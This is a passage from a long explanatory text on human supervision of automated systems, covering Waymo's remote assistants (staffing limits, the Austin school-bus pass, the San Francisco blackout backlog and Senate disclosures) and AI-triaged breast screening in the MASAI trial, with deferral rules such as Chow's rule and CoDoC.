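All of these fleets repeated the same few tasks, mostly at workstations that the researchers had set up, so they offer little evidence about new sites. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a harder test on the streets of Seoul, where remote employees each watch twenty or more sidewalk robots. If the remaining 0.8% of the route took 0.8% of the time, twenty robots would keep one person busy for only 16% of a shift. The true share is probably higher, because the employees step in at crosswalks and when a robot is jammed or has a stuck wheel,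 and the robot covers little ground at those times. As long as a person has to steer the robot across every street, ten times as many deliveries will produce about ten times as many calls for help, however much the policy has learned.

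## Remote assistants for Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software is uncertain about something, it sends a question to an employee called a *remote assistant*, who answers it, and the car drives on. Unlike the operators in Seoul who steer delivery robots across streets, these assistants don't steer the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

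### What a car sends and what an assistant can answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) illustrates the procedure with a car that can't determine which lane is closed at a construction site because the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question to a remote assistant, who sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected around it. The assistant can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The assistant then tells the car which lane is closed.

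When answering the car's question isn't enough, an assistant can ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated situations, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car has to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars normally stay off private driveways, but the assistant's guidance lets the car use one to get out of the way.

The car keeps monitoring the road and controlling its own steering and brakes while it waits for advice, so it can delay following a suggested path or ignore it. Often the answer isn't needed, because the obstacle has moved or the software has resolved the question itself. If a car has stopped and can't continue even with advice, a roadside crew comes to drive it away.

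This is system-gated supervision in a pure form, so the assistants can help only with problems that the car has recognised.

### Advice and remote driving

In *remote driving*, a person operates the steering and brakes over a network, so any delay in the video also delays the braking. A remote assistant's advice can arrive a few seconds late without causing a collision, as long as the car can drive safely in the meantime.

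In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they used remote assistants. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's assistants can advise its driverless trucks but cannot drive them, and a truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Tesla also allows remote driving. In its reply to Markey, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An assistant can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

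Waymo has a much more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the way. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### What seven companies told the Senate

At a Senate hearing on February 4, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's assistants worked in the Philippines. Politicians from both parties objected, and Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the transportation secretary to investigate the use of assistants abroad.

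Waymo's letter followed on February 17. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. After each request, an assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car, provided they have passed a test for that type of request. The easiest requests involve checking whether a car is empty or clean.

A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and speaks to the police. In Santa Monica, for example, a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

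In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) set out what the seven companies had disclosed. It includes the time that a signal takes to travel one way between a car and an assistant:

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Waymo, assistants in the Philippines | 250 |
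| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back |
| Zoox | at worst 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | no figure |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and they worry that an assistant may respond to an outdated picture. They acknowledge that no research has found how long a delay makes remote advice dangerous. Waymo replied that its cars don't request help with avoiding collisions, and that each exchange takes "a matter of seconds". Using an assistant in the Philippines adds a fifth of a second to the round trip, which matters little if the exchange takes ten seconds.

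The Senate report also criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo responds that it trains them on American road rules, tests them on each kind of request, and retrains them every six months. In 2025 it had the auditing company TÜV SÜD examine the programme and visit one of the sites for several days. The audit looked at whether the assistants were giving advice or driving, among other things, and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the industry's own guidelines.

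All seven companies refused to say how often their cars request help. May Mobility argued that the figure changes constantly and that companies measure it differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo called its figure a trade secret, but disclosed that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Motional disclosed what share of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, but not the total number of interactions. That share fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% in 2026, after the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

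How often Waymo's cars ask for help is not public, so nobody outside the company can judge whether it has enough remote assistants. The figure matters more for this purpose than as a measure of how autonomous the cars are, which is how Markey's staff treat it. It reflects autonomy only partly, because a car that asks often may just be cautious, and Waymo's cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed. Markey (2026) himself accepts, in a letter to the federal road-safety regulator, that assistants may be an important safeguard.

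### How often a Waymo car could ask

Waymo's published figures do set an upper limit. Seventy assistants supply 70 hours of attention every hour. Because the workload cannot stay above 1 for long, the average for each of the 3,000 cars is at most

70 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 3,000 = 84 seconds of attention per hour

The same calculation works for rides. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 106 seconds for each of 400,000 rides. The number of requests then depends on how long each one occupies an assistant:

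| Assistant's time per request | Most requests per car per hour | Most requests per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 60 seconds | 1.4 | 1.8 |

These limits are an inference, not figures from Waymo. They assume that the number of assistants stays near 70 all week and that all of them do nothing but answer requests. The hourly limit also assumes that all 3,000 cars are on the road day and night. If only half were, each could send requests twice as often. The times per request are guesses based on Waymo's statement that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. Requests that a car resolves before an assistant opens them don't count toward the limits, because they take up no assistant's time.

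The true rate is probably well below these limits, since the staff must also cover busy evenings and deal with collisions. At a workload of 0.7, the limit for 30-second requests falls from 3.5 to 2.5 per ride. Waymo's figures are also compatible with the assumption in Goodall's national estimate that a car would need less than one second of help per hour.

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the staffing figure as proof that the cars are not "just remote-controlled cars". One assistant for every 43 cars rules out continuous remote driving. Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles. But Waymo's ratio doesn't show how often a car needs help, which could be on every ride or every hundredth.

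### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.

According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove past before an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

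Asking the assistant made the result worse, because the car had already done the right thing and would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. The assistant was in Michigan, so the distance to the Philippines and a foreign licence are unlikely explanations for the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

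All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident disproves that general claim. Waymo also makes a narrower claim, that its cars refuse paths that are unsafe under current conditions. In its example, a car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter the path. The car could check that advice because it could detect the cyclist. In Austin, the assistant answered a factual question that the car had been unable to settle, rather than suggesting a path.

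A calculation with invented figures shows why a car might follow such an answer. Suppose its software puts the chance that the bus has active signals at 80%, and assistants answer this question correctly 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance after a "No" is

(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 17%

The assistant's answer has lowered the chance that the vehicle is a school bus from more than 50% to 17%. That is still a good reason to wait, because passing a bus while children are boarding is so much worse than waiting another minute. The car could also send the question to a second assistant. If both answered "No" and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 1%. In practice, two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

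Before this incident, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On December 10, 2025, Waymo told the federal regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The remote assistant gave the wrong answer a month later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another illegal pass on March 25. A software update can't keep an assistant's wrong answer from causing an illegal pass unless it changes how the car uses that answer.

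### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They sometimes also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, a precaution Waymo introduced when its service was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

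Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a January conference of the state's utilities regulator, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed the number of stops in a filing to the regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., the number of questions from the cars rose far above normal, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

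The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve them after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more.

The delays also affected emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. Seven reports describe Waymo cars blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

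These figures are probably too low, because city staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. The agency also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the cars' effect from the power cut's. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension stops new rides, but cars already on the road still have to cross intersections where the traffic lights are out to return to base.

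Callers to Waymo's hotline for first responders also had to queue. The hotline was supposed to help the city when cars got stuck, but it failed during the same event that stranded them. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

### Why staffing for the average fails

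The average workload is almost useless as a guide to a surge like the one in San Francisco. Suppose Waymo has 70 assistants who take 30 seconds per request, and that ordinary requests keep half of them busy. The other 35 can answer 70 extra requests a minute. Then the lights go out, and 800 cars each ask one question:

time to answer them all = 800 ÷ 70 = 11.4 minutes

The 800 extra requests would raise the average workload for the whole day only from 50% to 50.4%, but with 35 assistants free, the average car would wait nearly six minutes. Waymo would need 400 free assistants to answer all the extra requests within a minute.

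That assumes each car asks only once. In a large power cut, a car that has crossed one dark intersection soon reaches another. If all 800 cars keep asking, the 35 free assistants can answer each car only once every 11.4 minutes. Whatever part of that time the car doesn't spend driving, it spends standing in the road:

| Driving time before the next question | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|
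| 2 minutes | about 660 of 800 |
| 5 minutes | about 450 |
| 10 minutes | about 100 |
| 20 minutes | about 20 |

The 30 seconds per request, the share of assistants who are busy and the driving times are invented. The staff of 70 is Waymo's figure for February. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, so the real backlog was probably smaller than the worst of these cases, but the pattern would be similar. Hiring 35 more assistants would reduce the number of stationary cars in the first row only from 660 to about 520. If the cars requested help a fifth as often, the number would fall to 100.

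If Waymo had five times as many cars in the same city and five times as many assistants, the wait for an assistant after a power cut would be the same. Expanding to other cities gives some protection against long waits, because assistants who normally serve Phoenix or Miami can help during a power cut in San Francisco.

Stopping to wait is a sensible precaution when one car is uncertain, but it works poorly when hundreds of cars do it in the same streets. Some of the stalled cars blocked others. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard for assistants who handle each car's request separately.

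Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions its cars ask. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there ask less often about dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in such questions also triggers an internal alert, which should help staff act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described further changes, including more training for the hotline's staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

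Marking a region shortens the queue by letting cars cross without an assistant's confirmation. Whether that makes crossings riskier depends on how often assistants used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo has not disclosed. If they nearly always confirmed that it was safe to cross, the questions achieved little and dropping them adds little risk. Zoox instead monitors how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service if necessary, according to its reply to Markey.

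At the same hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It also refused to give the ratio of assistants to cars, although it had published the number of each two weeks earlier. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got into the car and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

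### A larger fleet and proposals for rules

By October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars. It reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) adds that Waymo would fund the expansion from $5 billion it had just raised.

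At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 assistants on duty. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so 467 posts would take nearly 2,000 people. To manage with 70 on duty, Waymo would have to cut the assistants' time per car by 85%. It expects requests per mile to keep falling and plans to adjust its staffing to match. Part of that decline may come from learning from interventions, as in the robot fleets. Motional, for instance, told Markey that the paths its assistants review can become training data for all its cars.

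The industry has had voluntary guidelines on remote assistance since 2023, but Markey's staff found no federal standards in March 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill to regulate where assistants may work, how long signals may take, what qualifications assistants need and what companies must report. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of drone operators described earlier, had already called for regulation after the power cut.

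Rules on assistants' location and signal delay would not have prevented either failure described here. An assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus, and the cars in San Francisco waited because the assistants were busy, not because signals were slow. Reporting requirements could help more if they covered how often cars request help and how long they wait, in a crisis as well as on an average day.

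San Francisco's proposals address the problem more directly. The city wants California to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet and to make companies test these plans with local agencies. It also wants data on the number, length and location of stops. Companies already report stops of two minutes or more to the state regulator, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its reports, so the city can't use them for planning.

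### The freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, as Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports. The department, which had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, called the new ones an imminent hazard to public safety. It also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

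Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets. The restriction in California will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

Despite these failures, Waymo has a strong crash record. Waymo reported in its letter to Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own, but the difference is large. The figure doesn't include cars that illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone or that block an ambulance.

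Waymo's example of a question for an assistant was an unusual pattern of cones at a construction site. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one detects no problem to send to an assistant. A car that does request help has much less time to wait for an answer on a freeway than on a city street. At 65 mph it travels about 950 feet in ten seconds, so it has to recognise the closure from far away or slow down and leave the lane before the answer arrives.

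## Breast screening where AI decides how many doctors look

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a radiologist examined every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and an AI system decided whether a second radiologist should examine it too.

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, finding one more cancer takes about 2,300 second readings, and many countries are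 short of radiologists.

### How the score set the number of readers

In the AI arm of the trial, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10:

| Score | Risk | Radiologists | Program marks suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One | No |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | Yes |
| 10 | High | Two | Yes |

The program also flagged roughly the top 1% as "extra high risk", and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists saw the score from the start but switched on the marks only after reading the image themselves. If the program produced no score, the mammogram went to ordinary double reading. In the other arm, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The same 16 radiologists worked in both arms and rolled a die before each session to decide which arm to read for.

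### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly after the screening. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, which are the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

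| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| False positives | 1.5% (1.4 to 1.6) | 1.4% (1.3 to 1.6) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

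The 44% reduction in readings follows from a short formula:

readings per woman = 1 + share read twice + 2 × share sent to a consensus meeting

In the AI arm, that comes to 1 + 0.079 + 2 × 0.038 = 1.155, compared with 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.037 = 2.074 for ordinary double reading. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the AI arm saved about 970 hours. A different threshold could not have saved much more. As long as a radiologist reads every mammogram once and consensus meetings stay as common, the saving can't exceed about 48%, and twice as many women will need twice as many hours.

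The effect of AI on interval cancers is uncertain. They occurred in 82 women in the AI arm and 93 in the comparison arm. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, writes that AI reduced them by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI arm narrowly passed their test.

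Radiologists in the AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. Some may be dangerous cancers caught one screening earlier, while others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive, that the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase. Early detection is therefore the likelier explanation for most of them. The next round of screening should help to settle the question, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI arm if the extra ones were caught early.

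Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This increase does not settle the question, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity.

### Why laboratory studies could not have shown this

Studies of deferral often collect people's answers and then calculate what would have happened if a rule had chosen between the person and the AI. Jain and colleagues did this with their fact-checkers in their first experiment. The calculation assumes that people would have given the same answers under the rule.

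In MASAI, a radiologist who opened a mammogram with a score of 3 knew that the AI had rated it low-risk and that probably nobody else would read it. Lång and colleagues wanted this knowledge to affect the reading. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew that cancer was rare among the mammograms they were reading, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was common. A trial can test this effect, which a recalculation of old readings cannot. It can also follow the women whom radiologists sent home under the new procedure and count the cancers that appear later.

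However, the trial can't show which part of the procedure worked. Removing second readings is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the scores and marks presumably helped radiologists find the extra ones. Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the same program on the images from the other arm. This will let them compare how radiologists read images of similar risk with and without AI.

### Chow's rule and learned deferral

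MASAI used fixed thresholds. The classical theory of deferral derives a threshold by comparing expected costs, like the act-or-ask rule for the robot arm. Suppose a wrong decision costs L, a human reading costs c, and the human reader is always right. The model should then hand over the case when

probability that the model is wrong > c ÷ L

Under Chow's rule, if a mistake costs 50 times as much as a reading, a person should read every case that the model has more than a 2% chance of getting wrong.

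*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker is perfect. Radiologists are not, since about a quarter of the cancers in MASAI's double-reading arm appeared only after screening. With an imperfect reader, the condition becomes

probability that the model is wrong − probability that the person is wrong > c ÷ L

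Here are four invented cases, again with c ÷ L at 2%:

| Mammogram | Model wrong | Radiologist wrong | Chow's rule | With the radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 1% | 1% | Model decides | Model decides |
| Scar from old surgery | 10% | 3% | Person decides | Person decides |
| Faint shadow | 4% | 3% | Person decides | Model decides |
| Hard for both | 30% | 35% | Person decides | Model decides |

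The act-or-ask rule also allowed for the person's mistakes, but it assumed the same 80% success rate for every question. *Learned deferral* uses past decisions to estimate where the person tends to go wrong. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes how to train a classifier together with a *rejector*, which decides whether to use the classifier's answer or the expert's. Training requires only a sample of the expert's decisions.

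The expert may also have information that the model lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who has the patient's medical records while the AI has only the chest X-ray. Such a doctor can be worth consulting even if they are no better than the AI at reading the image.

### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial diagnostic program, for legal and regulatory reasons. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, therefore built a deferral system, CoDoC, that needs only the program's confidence score. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. For each score, it calculates the advantage of using the clinician's decision instead of the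 AI's:

advantage = λ × gain in cancers caught + (1 − λ) × gain in healthy patients cleared

One gain is a share of all cancers and the other is a share of all healthy patients. The weight given to catching cancers is λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that at scores near 0.6 clinicians catch an extra 1% of all cancers but clear 0.4% fewer healthy patients. With λ at 0.5, the clinicians' advantage is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points, so a clinician decides. Lowering λ to 0.2 changes the advantage to 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12 points, so the AI decides.

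Few patients have cancer, so the figures for any single score are unreliable. In the British data, only 243 of the 12,169 cases used to fit the system were cancers. CoDoC therefore smooths the figures across neighbouring scores before identifying the scores with a positive advantage.

The researchers then tested it on old records from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months:

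| Who decides | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to clear more healthy women | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the last two rows, CoDoC passed uncertain cases to the full double-reading procedure. Dvijotham and colleagues reported that CoDoC caught as many cancers as double reading with 25% fewer false positives, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. The table's last row shows about 21% fewer false positives, so the 25% presumably comes from a slightly different setting.

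They also tried passing uncertain cases to one reader, who then did only 15% of a single reader's normal workload. They call the result more accurate than double reading. It cleared slightly more healthy women, but it caught 64.4% of cancers instead of 67.6%, which is about 13 fewer of the 414 women with cancer. In their statistical tests, they counted a drop of up to five percentage points as equivalent, which is generous when the drop means missed cancers.

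CoDoC also worked with only some diagnostic programs. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial programs. With the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have helped significantly.

Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC's medical settings as hypothetical, and the published gains come from old records. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learned deferral on medical images using human readers' decisions. They added a third option, passing the case to a person along with the AI's guidance. This beat ordinary learned deferral, people alone, the AI alone and people who always had guidance. MASAI had a simpler version of this option, since its radiologists saw the AI's marks only on mammograms with scores of 8 or more.

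### When the AI is wrong

MASAI's false-positive rate hardly changed, so its radiologists did not accept every warning. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the program flagged as extra high risk. Experiments with deliberate errors have produced much worse results.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

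| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group classified fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The fact-checkers over-relied on AI in the same way. Sánchez cautions that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

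A second experiment in the review is closer to what could go wrong in MASAI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, which suggests that a missing prompt can also mislead a reader.

Two unaided readers, each with 71% sensitivity, would find 92% of such cancers if their mistakes were independent, compared with 39% for one reader with AI. This comparison is a worst case, because the test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors and real readers often miss the same things. In Sweden, the second reader also sees the first one's assessment. But the comparison shows how a low AI score can do harm by removing a reader and making the remaining one less alert.

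Trust may also grow with time. The AI arm's cancer detection rate was 20% higher than the other arm's after 80,000 women had joined the trial, and 29% higher at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become used to the program and trusted it more. More trust helps while the program is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of its safety could later lead to over-reliance. Doctors may also lose some skill. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez notes that this before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes.

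### Low scores and hidden cancers

A risk score doesn't measure missing information. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, and the mammogram may then get a low score even though it shows too little to rule out cancer. A second radiologist may not help either. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 68.9% of cases, radiologists could see no abnormality even in retrospect.

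These women needed a different test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in which AI selected women who were at high risk despite a negative mammogram. Among those who then had an MRI scan, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower. As with the robot arm's force sensor, another measurement can help more than another opinion. But this works only if the program can recognise a high risk that radiologists don't see.

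Some kinds of gaps in the information can be listed in advance, so identifying them doesn't require a score. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of Google's screening software, excluded mammograms with missing views, low resolution or breast implants from AI analysis.

MASAI's defence is that the score doesn't have to measure uncertainty. It has to identify the mammograms on which a second reading is likely to find something, and it did this well. Lång and colleagues give the figures for the first 40,000 women in the AI arm:

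| Score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

Fact-checkers judged only the sentences for which the AI's confidence was low, whereas in MASAI doctors gave the most attention to the mammograms that the program scored as most suspicious. False alarms therefore got a second reader, but a cancer with a score of 2 was read by one doctor, without any marks from the program.

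The table can't show how many cancers these single readers missed. Better software may not reduce that number much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of an AI model on Norwegian mammograms. The share of cancers found at screening that scored 10 rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. With either version, MASAI's rule would therefore have assigned only one reader to more than half of the women with interval cancers.

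The best evidence against this objection is that the trial's AI arm had slightly fewer interval cancers overall. If single reading had missed many more cancers, that arm should have had clearly more. But single reading may still have missed more cancers if the AI arm caught enough extra ones on other mammograms to make up for them. Lång's team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

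### Other programmes and routine use

All the readings in MASAI were done at one centre, with one brand of mammography machine, one AI program and mostly experienced radiologists. The screening programme also recalls few women by international standards. The AI's developers had set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of mammograms, but 21% of the first 40,000 women got a 1 and only 7.2% got a 10. A programme elsewhere could therefore have more or fewer second readings with the same threshold. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there are no routine second readings to eliminate.

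Results also depend on how a programme uses AI. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI combined with one reader found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. In a Spanish study, two readers found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, but using AI this way did not reduce the number of readings and slightly increased recalls.

Evidence from larger programmes is consistent with MASAI's results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a test of AI in Germany's national programme, which also requires two readings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites two studies of AI-supported reading. One found 17% more cancers with 34% less reading and 32% fewer false positives, and the other found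 18% more cancers. Because neither study was randomised, differences between the groups of women may explain part of these gains.

A much larger trial has just begun in England. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment is under way.

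### Removing the last reader

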